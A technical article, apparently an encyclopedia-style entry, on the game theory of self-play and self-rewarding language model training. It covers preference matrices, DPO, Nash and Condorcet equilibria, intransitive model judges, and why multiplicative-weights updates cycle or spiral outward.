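# Game-theoretic dynamics of self-play and self-rewarding language models

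## What self-play and self-reward training are

In self-play, a computer program improves by playing against copies of itself, against its own earlier versions, or at tasks it makes for itself. In self-reward training, a language model scores its own outputs and then learns from those scores. Self-play goes back to the checkers programs of the 1950s, and self-reward arrived with large language models. Researchers now use both to keep training models when human examples and ratings run short. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that take part in their own improvement. They classified 340 of these under training loops in which a model's own data, rewards or teaching signals update its weights, and they complain that the field's "self-" terms lump very different procedures together.

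Game theory applies here because the training target changes as the model learns. When a model learns from copies of itself or from its own scores, each update changes the opponent or scorer that the next update depends on, whereas a fixed set of examples stays the same throughout training. The dynamics of the resulting game determine whether training converges, cycles or diverges.

### The model as a policy

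Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about learning from rewards, such a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, treat the model as playing one-step rounds in which it sees a prompt, produces a whole response and receives one reward. Most of the theory makes the same simplification, which fits a single answer better than a long conversation.

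The rewards usually come from comparisons. People see two responses to one prompt and pick the better, and a model of their choices turns the picks into numbers. The usual choice, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a reward $r$ and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference:

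$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

People choose a response 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher than the alternative's, and 88% of the time when it is two points higher. No set of rewards can represent circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Training then pushes the policy toward high reward, with a brake:

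$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty: the learned reward is accurate only near the responses that people compared, and without a brake the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best policy under the penalty has an exact form,

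$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two responses with rewards 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$ the better response rises to 73%; with $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to 99.995%.

How far training can move the policy depends on whether the reference policy stays fixed. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) keeps the starting model as the reference, while the general algorithm of Li and colleagues measures the penalty from the previous round's policy. Updating the reference each round limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the probability of the better response rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, with no change in the rewards.

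Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They solve the exact form above for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels because only the difference of rewards counts. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, for pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

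The DPO loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by more than that of the rejected one. The original form of DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. Self-play and self-reward training sample new responses from the current policy in each round (on-policy sampling), so they need a way to label those responses.

### The judge

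That something is the judge: whatever scores or compares responses. It may be a group of people, a learned reward model, a program that runs tests, or a language model with instructions to grade. (Chen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for learned or prompted evaluators, and call an evaluator with a guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, a verifier.)

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges. It tested three formats: the model compares two answers, grades one answer alone, or grades with a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when it judged two very similar answers in both orders, its verdict was consistent in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1's in 24%. In a test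 on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution, although it could solve some of these problems when asked directly.

Those models and rates are long out of date, but the result still matters because average agreement with people guarantees little once the judge supplies a training signal. Training raises the probability of whatever the judge overrates, so a fault that affects a few percent of ordinary responses can come to affect most of the trained policy's responses.

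### Players, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them choose. Under the standard definitions, given in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against given strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. Players may also randomise, as a policy does when it spreads its probability over several responses.

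In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, a task-setter poses a problem in algebra or geometry to a solver who has had time to prepare only one of the two subjects. The first number in each cell is the setter's payoff.

| | Solver prepares algebra | Solver prepares geometry |
|---|---|---|
| **Setter poses algebra** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Setter poses geometry** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

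If the setter always poses algebra, the solver's best response is to prepare algebra. The setter's best response is then to pose geometry, and the cycle continues without end. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, which gives each an expected payoff of zero. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common training scheme that is close to this game. The solver earns $s$, the fraction of its attempts that succeed, and the setter earns $1 - s$ on any task that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails. On such tasks the two payoffs add up to one, and subtracting a constant doesn't change any best response, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

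In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff. For example, two copies of a model answer the same arithmetic question, and each receives one point if their answers match.

| | Second copy answers 17 | Second copy answers 19 |
|---|---|---|
| **First copy answers 17** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First copy answers 19** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both copies answering 17 is an equilibrium, and so is both answering 19. In a third equilibrium, each copy gives each answer half the time. This one is unstable, because if either copy leans slightly toward 17, the other's best response is to answer 17 every time. The table doesn't show which number is the correct sum.

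Many games belong to neither kind, and an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Zhang and colleagues give, each prisoner serves 2 years if both lie and 7 if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to confess, and each serves 7 years instead of the 2 they would have served if both had lied.

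### From board games to language models

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described a checkers program that could play both sides of the board, which he found especially useful early in learning. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, it could play better than he could. He chose checkers partly because this kind of learning needs a definite goal and known rules, and he noted that many economic problems lack such rules. The learning loop improves play by the measure the experimenter has fixed, but it doesn't correct that measure. Samuel's program counted having more pieces than the opponent as an advantage. He wrote that if the sign of that one term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away.

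Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, applied the method to backgammon with a neural network that began with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. A later version, which also received some expert-designed features of the board as input, lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. TD-Gammon's training signal came largely from the network itself. At each move, the update shifted the network's estimate of one position toward its estimate of the next. The actual result of the game entered only at the last step, where it tied the estimates to real outcomes. Without that step, a network that gave every position the same value would have stopped learning, because the update is proportional to the difference between successive estimates.

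*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of each game. AlphaZero scored each finished game −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and within 24 hours it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program.

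These systems differed in which copy of themselves they played against. AlphaZero always played its latest version. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played the best version so far, which a new version replaced only after winning 55% of the games between them. According to *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past selves. Playing past selves is meant to stop a policy from forgetting how to beat opponents it has already overcome.

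*SPADE* (2026) traces self-play through Cicero, which combined a language model with strategic reasoning in the board game Diplomacy, to two 2024 methods that trained language models on their own outputs: SPIN, which pits a model against human-written answers, and Self-Rewarding Language Models. Neither method has an equivalent of a game's rules. The rules of chess score every finished game automatically and in the same way throughout training, and no style of play can change them. No comparable rules determine which of two essays is better. Most work has therefore stayed in areas that have a substitute for such rules. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that self-play for language models has mostly been limited to code and mathematics, where automatic checkers give reliable rewards.

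### Sorting the loops

Most of the training loops now in use can be distinguished by who plays and whether the judge changes with the player. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes self-play as one model taking several roles, which can include opponents with the same job or a problem-setter and a solver. Chen and colleagues make a distinction similar to the one about the judge, between improvement against a fixed outside evaluator and improvement in which the criteria also change.

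In self-play under a fixed judge, the policy's responses compete with one another or with those of an earlier version, and a judge that does not learn picks the winner. In self-play against human demonstrations, the policy competes with human-written answers that count as winners by definition, so the standard stays fixed while the policy moves toward it. In self-judging, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), one model writes several responses, grades each out of five and learns to prefer the best to the worst, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. In majority voting, the policy answers the same question many times and the most common answer is treated as correct, which makes the policy's own distribution the judge. Methods that pair a task-setter with a solver can use either a fixed or a changing judge. *CompassPlay* scores the solver with a Python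 interpreter or a proof checker, neither of which changes, whereas R-Zero, a method that *Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses for comparison, checks tasks by the consensus of the solver's own attempts.

The answer to the second question differs within a round and across rounds. In the procedure of Yuan and colleagues, the current model grades a batch of responses, and DPO then trains the next model on those grades. The grades stay fixed during that training, so each round is an ordinary problem with a fixed judge. There is no fixed payoff table across rounds, because the judge changes with the model. Some loops also combine reward signals. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* has one model both pose and solve tasks, and adds a self-reward to the score from a given reward function.

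With two players, improvement against a fixed evaluator need not converge, although Chen and colleagues call it convergent. The payoffs in the algebra-and-geometry game never change, yet a setter and a solver who keep playing best responses to each other's last move will cycle forever.

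## The preference game and its equilibrium

Self-play under a fixed judge is the easiest of these loops to write as a game, because the payoffs don't change as the model trains.

### The preference matrix

For a prompt with possible responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$, let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$. When the judge is a group of people, $P_{ij}$ is the share of them who prefer $y_i$. These probabilities form the preference matrix. Each response ties with itself, so $P_{ii} = 1/2$, and the two directions of a comparison add up to one, so $P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$. A language model judge violates the second condition if its verdict depends on which response comes first. Researchers usually restore the condition by querying the model in both orders and averaging the results.

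If one player answers with policy $\pi$ and the other with $\pi'$, the first player's win rate is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{i,j} \pi_i\, \pi'_j\, P_{ij}.$$

In the preference game, each player chooses a policy and receives its own win rate as the payoff. The two payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum, which is equivalent to zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players face the same matrix. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training a language model toward the policy with the best worst-case win rate,

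$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, provided that players may randomise. Its guaranteed win rate is exactly one half. The guarantee can't be higher, because an opponent who copies the policy wins half the time, and the symmetry of the game rules out a lower one. Two players who both use $\pi^*$ are in a Nash equilibrium. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies this policy with the maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory for choosing among candidates at random that Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

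### When every response has one score

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $P_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$, so preferences are always transitive and the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.7 and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.6, the odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. Response 1 must beat response 3 at odds of 7 to 2, or 78% of the time.

They also make the game trivial. The win rate of response $i$ against any policy $\pi'$ is $\sum_j \pi'_j\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)$, and every term in the sum grows with $r_i$. The response with the highest score is therefore the best response to every opponent, and the equilibrium is to give it every time. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) state in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, as the KL penalty goes to zero, maximising the reward and playing the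 preference game lead to the same response.

A weaker requirement is that the scores put every pair in the right order, whatever the exact probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, such scores exist if and only if the matrix contains no cycle. Even when they exist, a Bradley-Terry fit may produce scores that put some pairs in the wrong order. In their example, two of five people rank three responses 1, 2, 3 and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. A majority prefers response 3 to each of the others. But response 1 has a better average rank, because nobody puts it last, and the fit gives it the highest reward.

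### A cycle of three responses

Suppose response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.7, response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.6, and response 3 beats response 1 with probability 0.8. Each cell gives the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response 1** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.467 |
| **Response 2** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.467 |
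| **Response 3** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.567 |

If the opponent samples the three responses equally often, response 3 has the highest average win rate. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such comparisons gives responses 1 and 2 a reward of 0 and response 3 a reward of about 0.41, so training on these rewards selects response 3. The fitted model predicts that response 3 beats response 2 60% of the time, but it actually loses 60% of the time.

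No single response can be an equilibrium, since another one beats it. A mixture of two can't be either. Against a mixture of responses 1 and 2, for example, response 1 does better than response 2, so a player would drop response 2 and then lose to response 3. The equilibrium must use all three, and a player will only randomise among responses that do equally well. Each must therefore win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy $(p_1, p_2, p_3)$. Subtracting one half from every entry of the matrix turns this condition into three equations:

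$$0.2\,p_2 - 0.3\,p_3 = 0, \qquad -0.2\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_3 = 0, \qquad 0.3\,p_1 - 0.1\,p_2 = 0.$$

They give $p_3 = 2p_1$ and $p_2 = 3p_1$. Since the probabilities sum to one, the equilibrium is $(1/6,\, 1/2,\, 1/3)$. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. Response 2 gets half the probability because response 3 beats response 1 by the widest margin, and response 2 beats response 3.

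The response that a reward model scores highest also depends on which responses people compared, as Munos and colleagues point out. If 80% of the samples are response 3 and the other two make up 10% each, the fitted reward is highest for response 2. If the samples come from the equilibrium policy, all three rewards are equal. A preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the winner, avoids this dependence in principle, because its ideal fit is the matrix itself. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on rare pairs.

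### Condorcet winners and the Smith set

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. In Condorcet's paradox, a third of a group ranks three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another third ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of the group then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response more than half the time, so there can be at most one. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, the preference game has an equilibrium in a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and that this equilibrium is unique. This holds even if other responses form a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the equilibrium is to give the fourth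 every time.

When no Condorcet winner exists, the Smith set takes its place. This is the smallest non-empty set of responses in which each member beats every response outside the set. In the three-response example, it contains all three responses, and adding a fourth that lost to each of them would not change it.

An equilibrium policy never uses a response from outside the Smith set. If a policy mixes responses from inside and outside the set, an opponent can play only the inside responses, in the same proportions. The opponent then wins half the time against the inside responses and more than half the time against the others, which no equilibrium policy allows. If the policy used only outside responses, any member of the Smith set would beat it. However, an equilibrium policy need not use every response in the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give a cycle of four responses in which the equilibrium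 assigns probability one third to each of three responses and zero to the fourth.

Liu and colleagues also estimate how common these situations are. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. As the number of responses $n$ grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast, and the probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labelers. These theorems assume that each labeler draws a ranking independently from one distribution, in which the weights of the responses stay within fixed bounds as $n$ grows. That is plausible for a request for a poem, where thousands of answers are about equally good, but less so where one answer is correct and labelers can recognise it.

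### The game with a KL penalty

Munos and colleagues bring the KL penalty into the game by charging each player for leaving the reference policy:

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Each player's penalty is added to the other's payoff, so the payoffs still add up to one. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any $\beta > 0$. Without the penalty, the game can have many equilibria. For instance, if the judge is indifferent between all responses, every policy is an equilibrium.

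The penalty removes this ambiguity because it leaves each player with only one best response. Against a fixed opponent $\pi'$, a player faces the ordinary problem of maximising a reward under a KL penalty, with the win rate $P(y \succ \pi')$ as the reward. The exact solution of that problem is a single policy. Suppose now that the game had two equilibria, $(a, a')$ and $(b, b')$. In a constant-sum game, players can combine parts of different equilibria, so $(b, a')$ is an equilibrium too. Then $a$ and $b$ are both best responses to $a'$, and since there is only one, they are the same policy. The same argument applies to the second player. Swapping the players also gives an equilibrium, so both must use the same policy, and it satisfies

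$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta}.$$

Solving this equation for the three-response example with a uniform reference policy shows how far the penalty moves the equilibrium. The last column is the highest win rate any response achieves against the policy when the payoff excludes the penalty.

| $\beta$ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Highest win rate against it |
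|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.356 | 56.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.437 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 0.352 | 50.3% |
| No penalty | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 50.0% |

Response 3, the winner under uniform sampling, remains the most probable until $\beta$ falls below about 0.055. The penalised equilibrium gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, including those outside the Smith set. The results on Condorcet winners and Smith sets therefore hold only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero.

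To measure how far a policy is from the equilibrium, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, use the duality gap,

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} P_\beta(\pi_1 \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi_2} P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi_2).$$

The first term is the highest payoff any opponent can get against $\pi$, and the second is the lowest payoff $\pi$ gets against any opponent. The gap is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

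### How often model judges are intransitive

If judges were always transitive, a Condorcet winner would always exist and the equilibrium would rarely need to randomise. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges are transitive on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions with stored answers from many models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. For four sets of three models, they calculated the percentage of instructions on which each judge's preferences were non-transitive.

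| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that tossed a fair coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. Xu and colleagues reach a similar view because the order of the answers changed at least one of its three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the answers were hardest to tell apart. It also produced some cycles on instructions where the order changed none of its preferences, so order effects can't explain all of its cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the order effect but increased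 the number of cycles.

A count of cycles does not distinguish slight violations of transitivity from severe ones, so Xu and colleagues added a graded measure. They predict each win rate from the other two with the Bradley-Terry formula, then average the distance between prediction and observation. For GPT-4-Turbo, this deviation rose from 0.112 when the models were far apart to 0.143 when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 throughout.

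GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over all instructions, although the win rates still differed from the formula's predictions. The absence of cycles is less reassuring for training than for leaderboards, because the preference game is played separately on each prompt.

Later measurements vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but it counts every response that lies on a loop in a graph linking many responses to the same question. It also records a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order of the two responses. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, all three count. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures the share of groups of $k$ responses that contain a violation,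 which tends to rise with $k$. These percentages can't be compared without their definitions, and all of these judges are older than the leading models of 2026.

It is also unclear what causes the cycles. A judge that has a consistent ranking but gets each comparison wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$ will produce a cycle among three responses with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. Error rates between about 4% and 9% would be enough to produce all of GPT-4-Turbo's figures. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) likewise treats cycles as unreliable judgments and filters them out, though it grants that some are genuine, as when one response is more accurate and another more creative. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests a third explanation, that a model's choices may mix several consistent orderings, as in Condorcet's paradox.

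Random error is an old problem in paired comparisons. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the use of circular triads as a test of a judge's reliability to Kendall and Smith, and cites other work that finds more intransitivity between items of similar quality. Both noise and genuine trade-offs would produce that pattern. Repeating each comparison many times would help separate them, since averaging reduces random error without removing a cycle in the underlying probabilities.

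### The equilibrium as a training target

The main argument for the equilibrium is that it is defined for every preference matrix and selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. It also changes only slightly when the population changes slightly. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people, each with one firm preference and no others. The first type prefers response 2 to 1, the second 1 to 3, and the third 3 to 2. Maximising a fitted reward always gives response 1 if the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and response 2 if it makes up slightly more. When the first type is one percentage point below a third, the equilibrium gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%.

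The equilibrium also tolerates some errors in the learned preferences. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replaced the payoff $P_{ij}$ with $\Psi(P_{ij})$ for a general function $\Psi$ and asked which functions keep the good properties. Assuming that there are no ties and that $\Psi$ is continuous at one half, the equilibrium stays inside the Smith set if and only if

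$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(1/2) \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(1/2) \ \text{ for } t < 1/2.$$

The same conditions apply to a preference model that distorts the true probabilities in this way. It can misjudge every margin as long as it picks the right winner in each pair and the two probabilities it assigns to the pair add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee that the probabilities add up to one.

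These conditions do not determine the mixing probabilities. With the log-odds $\log(t/(1-t))$ as the payoff, the equilibrium in the three-response example gives the responses probabilities of about 15%, 53% and 32%. If the payoff records only which response usually wins, each gets a third. All of these policies choose only responses in the Smith set, and social choice theory gives no obvious reason to prefer one.

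Shi and colleagues also prove an impossibility result about preference matching, which aims to give each response a probability that reflects its support. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, a matching policy gives that response 51% of the time, whereas the equilibrium gives it every time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the matching policy gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. The result covers payoffs that are constant when a response is compared with itself and otherwise depend smoothly on the ratio of the two target probabilities. No such payoff can make the matching policy the only equilibrium in every case. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible responses would work, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

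The result covers games without a KL penalty, so these games do little to make a model reflect minority views in proportion, except where majority preferences form a cycle. A single player who maximises a Bradley-Terry reward with a KL penalty does reach the matching policy when $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is uniform.

Improving a response within a cycle can also reduce its equilibrium share. If response 3 beat response 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, the equilibrium would become $(1/7,\, 4/7,\, 2/7)$, and response 3's share would fall from 33% to 29%.

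The equilibrium also doesn't exploit weak opponents. In the original example, it wins exactly half the time against every policy, while always giving response 3 would win 57% of the time against a uniform opponent. Playing the equilibrium makes sense if the opponent may adapt, as it does in self-play, but is harder to justify for a finished model that users will compare with a few known rivals. The guarantee also applies only to the judge's preferences, including any faults in them.

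Reaching the equilibrium is a separate difficulty, because simple updates can circle around it and even methods designed to converge need to sample the right responses. Nan and colleagues constructed a game in which a standard iterative method keeps a large duality gap until it has drawn on the order of $e^{1/(4\beta)}$ samples, because it almost never samples the responses that would expose the policy's weakness. That factor is about 12 when $\beta = 0.1$ and about 72 billion when $\beta = 0.01$.

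## Why simple self-play updates cycle or concentrate

The most direct way to look for the equilibrium is to train the policy to beat its current version, make the result the new opponent, and repeat. If one response beats all the others in the preference matrix, small steps lead the policy to it. If the preferences form a cycle, the policy circles the equilibrium, and with steps of a fixed size it moves further away each time around.

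### One round as a reweighting

Suppose the current policy $\pi_t$ is both the opponent and the reference policy. The next policy maximises

$$P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

With the win rate $w_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t)$ as the reward, the exact solution for a KL-penalised reward gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, w_t(y)}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

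Each round multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of $\eta$ times its win rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Game theorists call this rule multiplicative weights, or Hedge. A weaker penalty $\beta$ means a larger step $\eta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response wins 60% of the time against the current policy and another wins 50%, the ratio of the first's probability to the second's grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a single round.

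When $\eta$ is small, the factor is close to $1 + \eta\,(w_t(y) - 1/2)$, because the policy's average win rate against itself is always one half. In the limit of many tiny steps, with time $s$ equal to $\eta$ times the number of rounds, the update becomes the replicator equation:

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{ds} = \pi(y)\left(w(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Biologists use this equation for populations in which a type spreads in proportion to its advantage over the average. Here the types are responses.

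### Orbits in continuous time

The simplest cycle is rock-paper-scissors with a margin $a$ between 0 and 1/2. Response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 1, each with probability $1/2 + a$. The equilibrium $\pi^*$ gives each response a third of the time. To see whether the policy approaches it, take the distance $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi)$ and differentiate it along the replicator equation:

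$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = -\sum_y \pi^*(y)\left(w(y) - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac12 - P(\pi^* \succ \pi).$$

Every response wins half the time against $\pi^*$, so every policy does too, and the right-hand side is zero. The policy's distance from the equilibrium therefore never changes. In rock-paper-scissors, this keeps the product $\pi_1\pi_2\pi_3$ constant. A policy that starts at 50%, 25% and 25% has a product of 1/32, and each response's share then swings between 19% and 50%. The policy first favours response 1, then response 3, which beats response 1, then response 2, and then response 1 again.

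*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version for two players in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy. Almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property known as Poincaré recurrence. The proof combines a conserved quantity with the fact that the flow preserves volume in suitable coordinates, so a region of starting points can't shrink to a single point. The proof works for a broad class of penalties, so replacing the KL divergence with another penalty in that class does not remove the cycling. The result also covers a task-setter and a solver who keep moving among types of task in response to each other.

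When a model plays itself, both players start from the same policy. Such starts are so rare among all possible pairs that a result about "almost every trajectory" could exclude them all. Boone and Piliouras (2019) studied this case in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*. They proved that the orbits are exactly periodic for a single policy with three responses that beat one another in a cycle. With more responses, the dynamics are recurrent if and only if some equilibrium uses every response; otherwise, the responses that no equilibrium uses die out.

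If $\pi^*$ always gives a Condorcet winner, then $P(\pi^* \succ \pi)$ exceeds one half for every other policy. By the last result, the distance then keeps falling and the policy converges, even if the remaining responses form a cycle. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) shows more generally that, under regularised learning, the points that attract all nearby trajectories are exactly the strict equilibria, where any player who deviates alone does worse. The preference game has a strict equilibrium only if it has a Condorcet winner.

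### Outward spirals in discrete time

Actual training moves in rounds. With a cycle and an equilibrium that uses every response, one round of multiplicative weights changes the distance by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\,(w_t(y) - 1/2)}.$$

The exponents average to zero under $\pi_t$. Because the exponential function is convex, the average of the exponentials is at least one, and it equals one only if all the win rates are equal. The distance therefore grows in every round, for any step size, unless the policy is already at the equilibrium. Each step follows a tangent to the orbit, which leads outside the curve. Boone and Piliouras report that earlier work found the same for discrete steps, with trajectories drifting to the boundary, where some strategies have almost no probability.

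Smaller steps slow the spiral. The growth per round is roughly $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of the win rates. Near the equilibrium with $a = 0.2$ and $\eta = 1$, a lap takes about 55 rounds and the deviation grows by 44% per lap. With $\eta = 0.1$, a lap takes about 544 rounds and adds 3.7%. With $\eta = 10$, which corresponds to a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the spiral takes only a few rounds to reach the boundary:

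| Round | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.031 |
| 3 | 7.2% | 19.6% | 73.2% | 0.010 |
| 6 | 6.8% | 91.5% | 1.6% | 0.001 |
| 9 | 96.2% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.00007 |

By round 9, an opponent who always gives response 3 beats the policy 69% of the time. The policy also stays near each response longer as it approaches the boundary. Someone who stopped the run at round 9 could easily conclude that the policy had settled on response 1.

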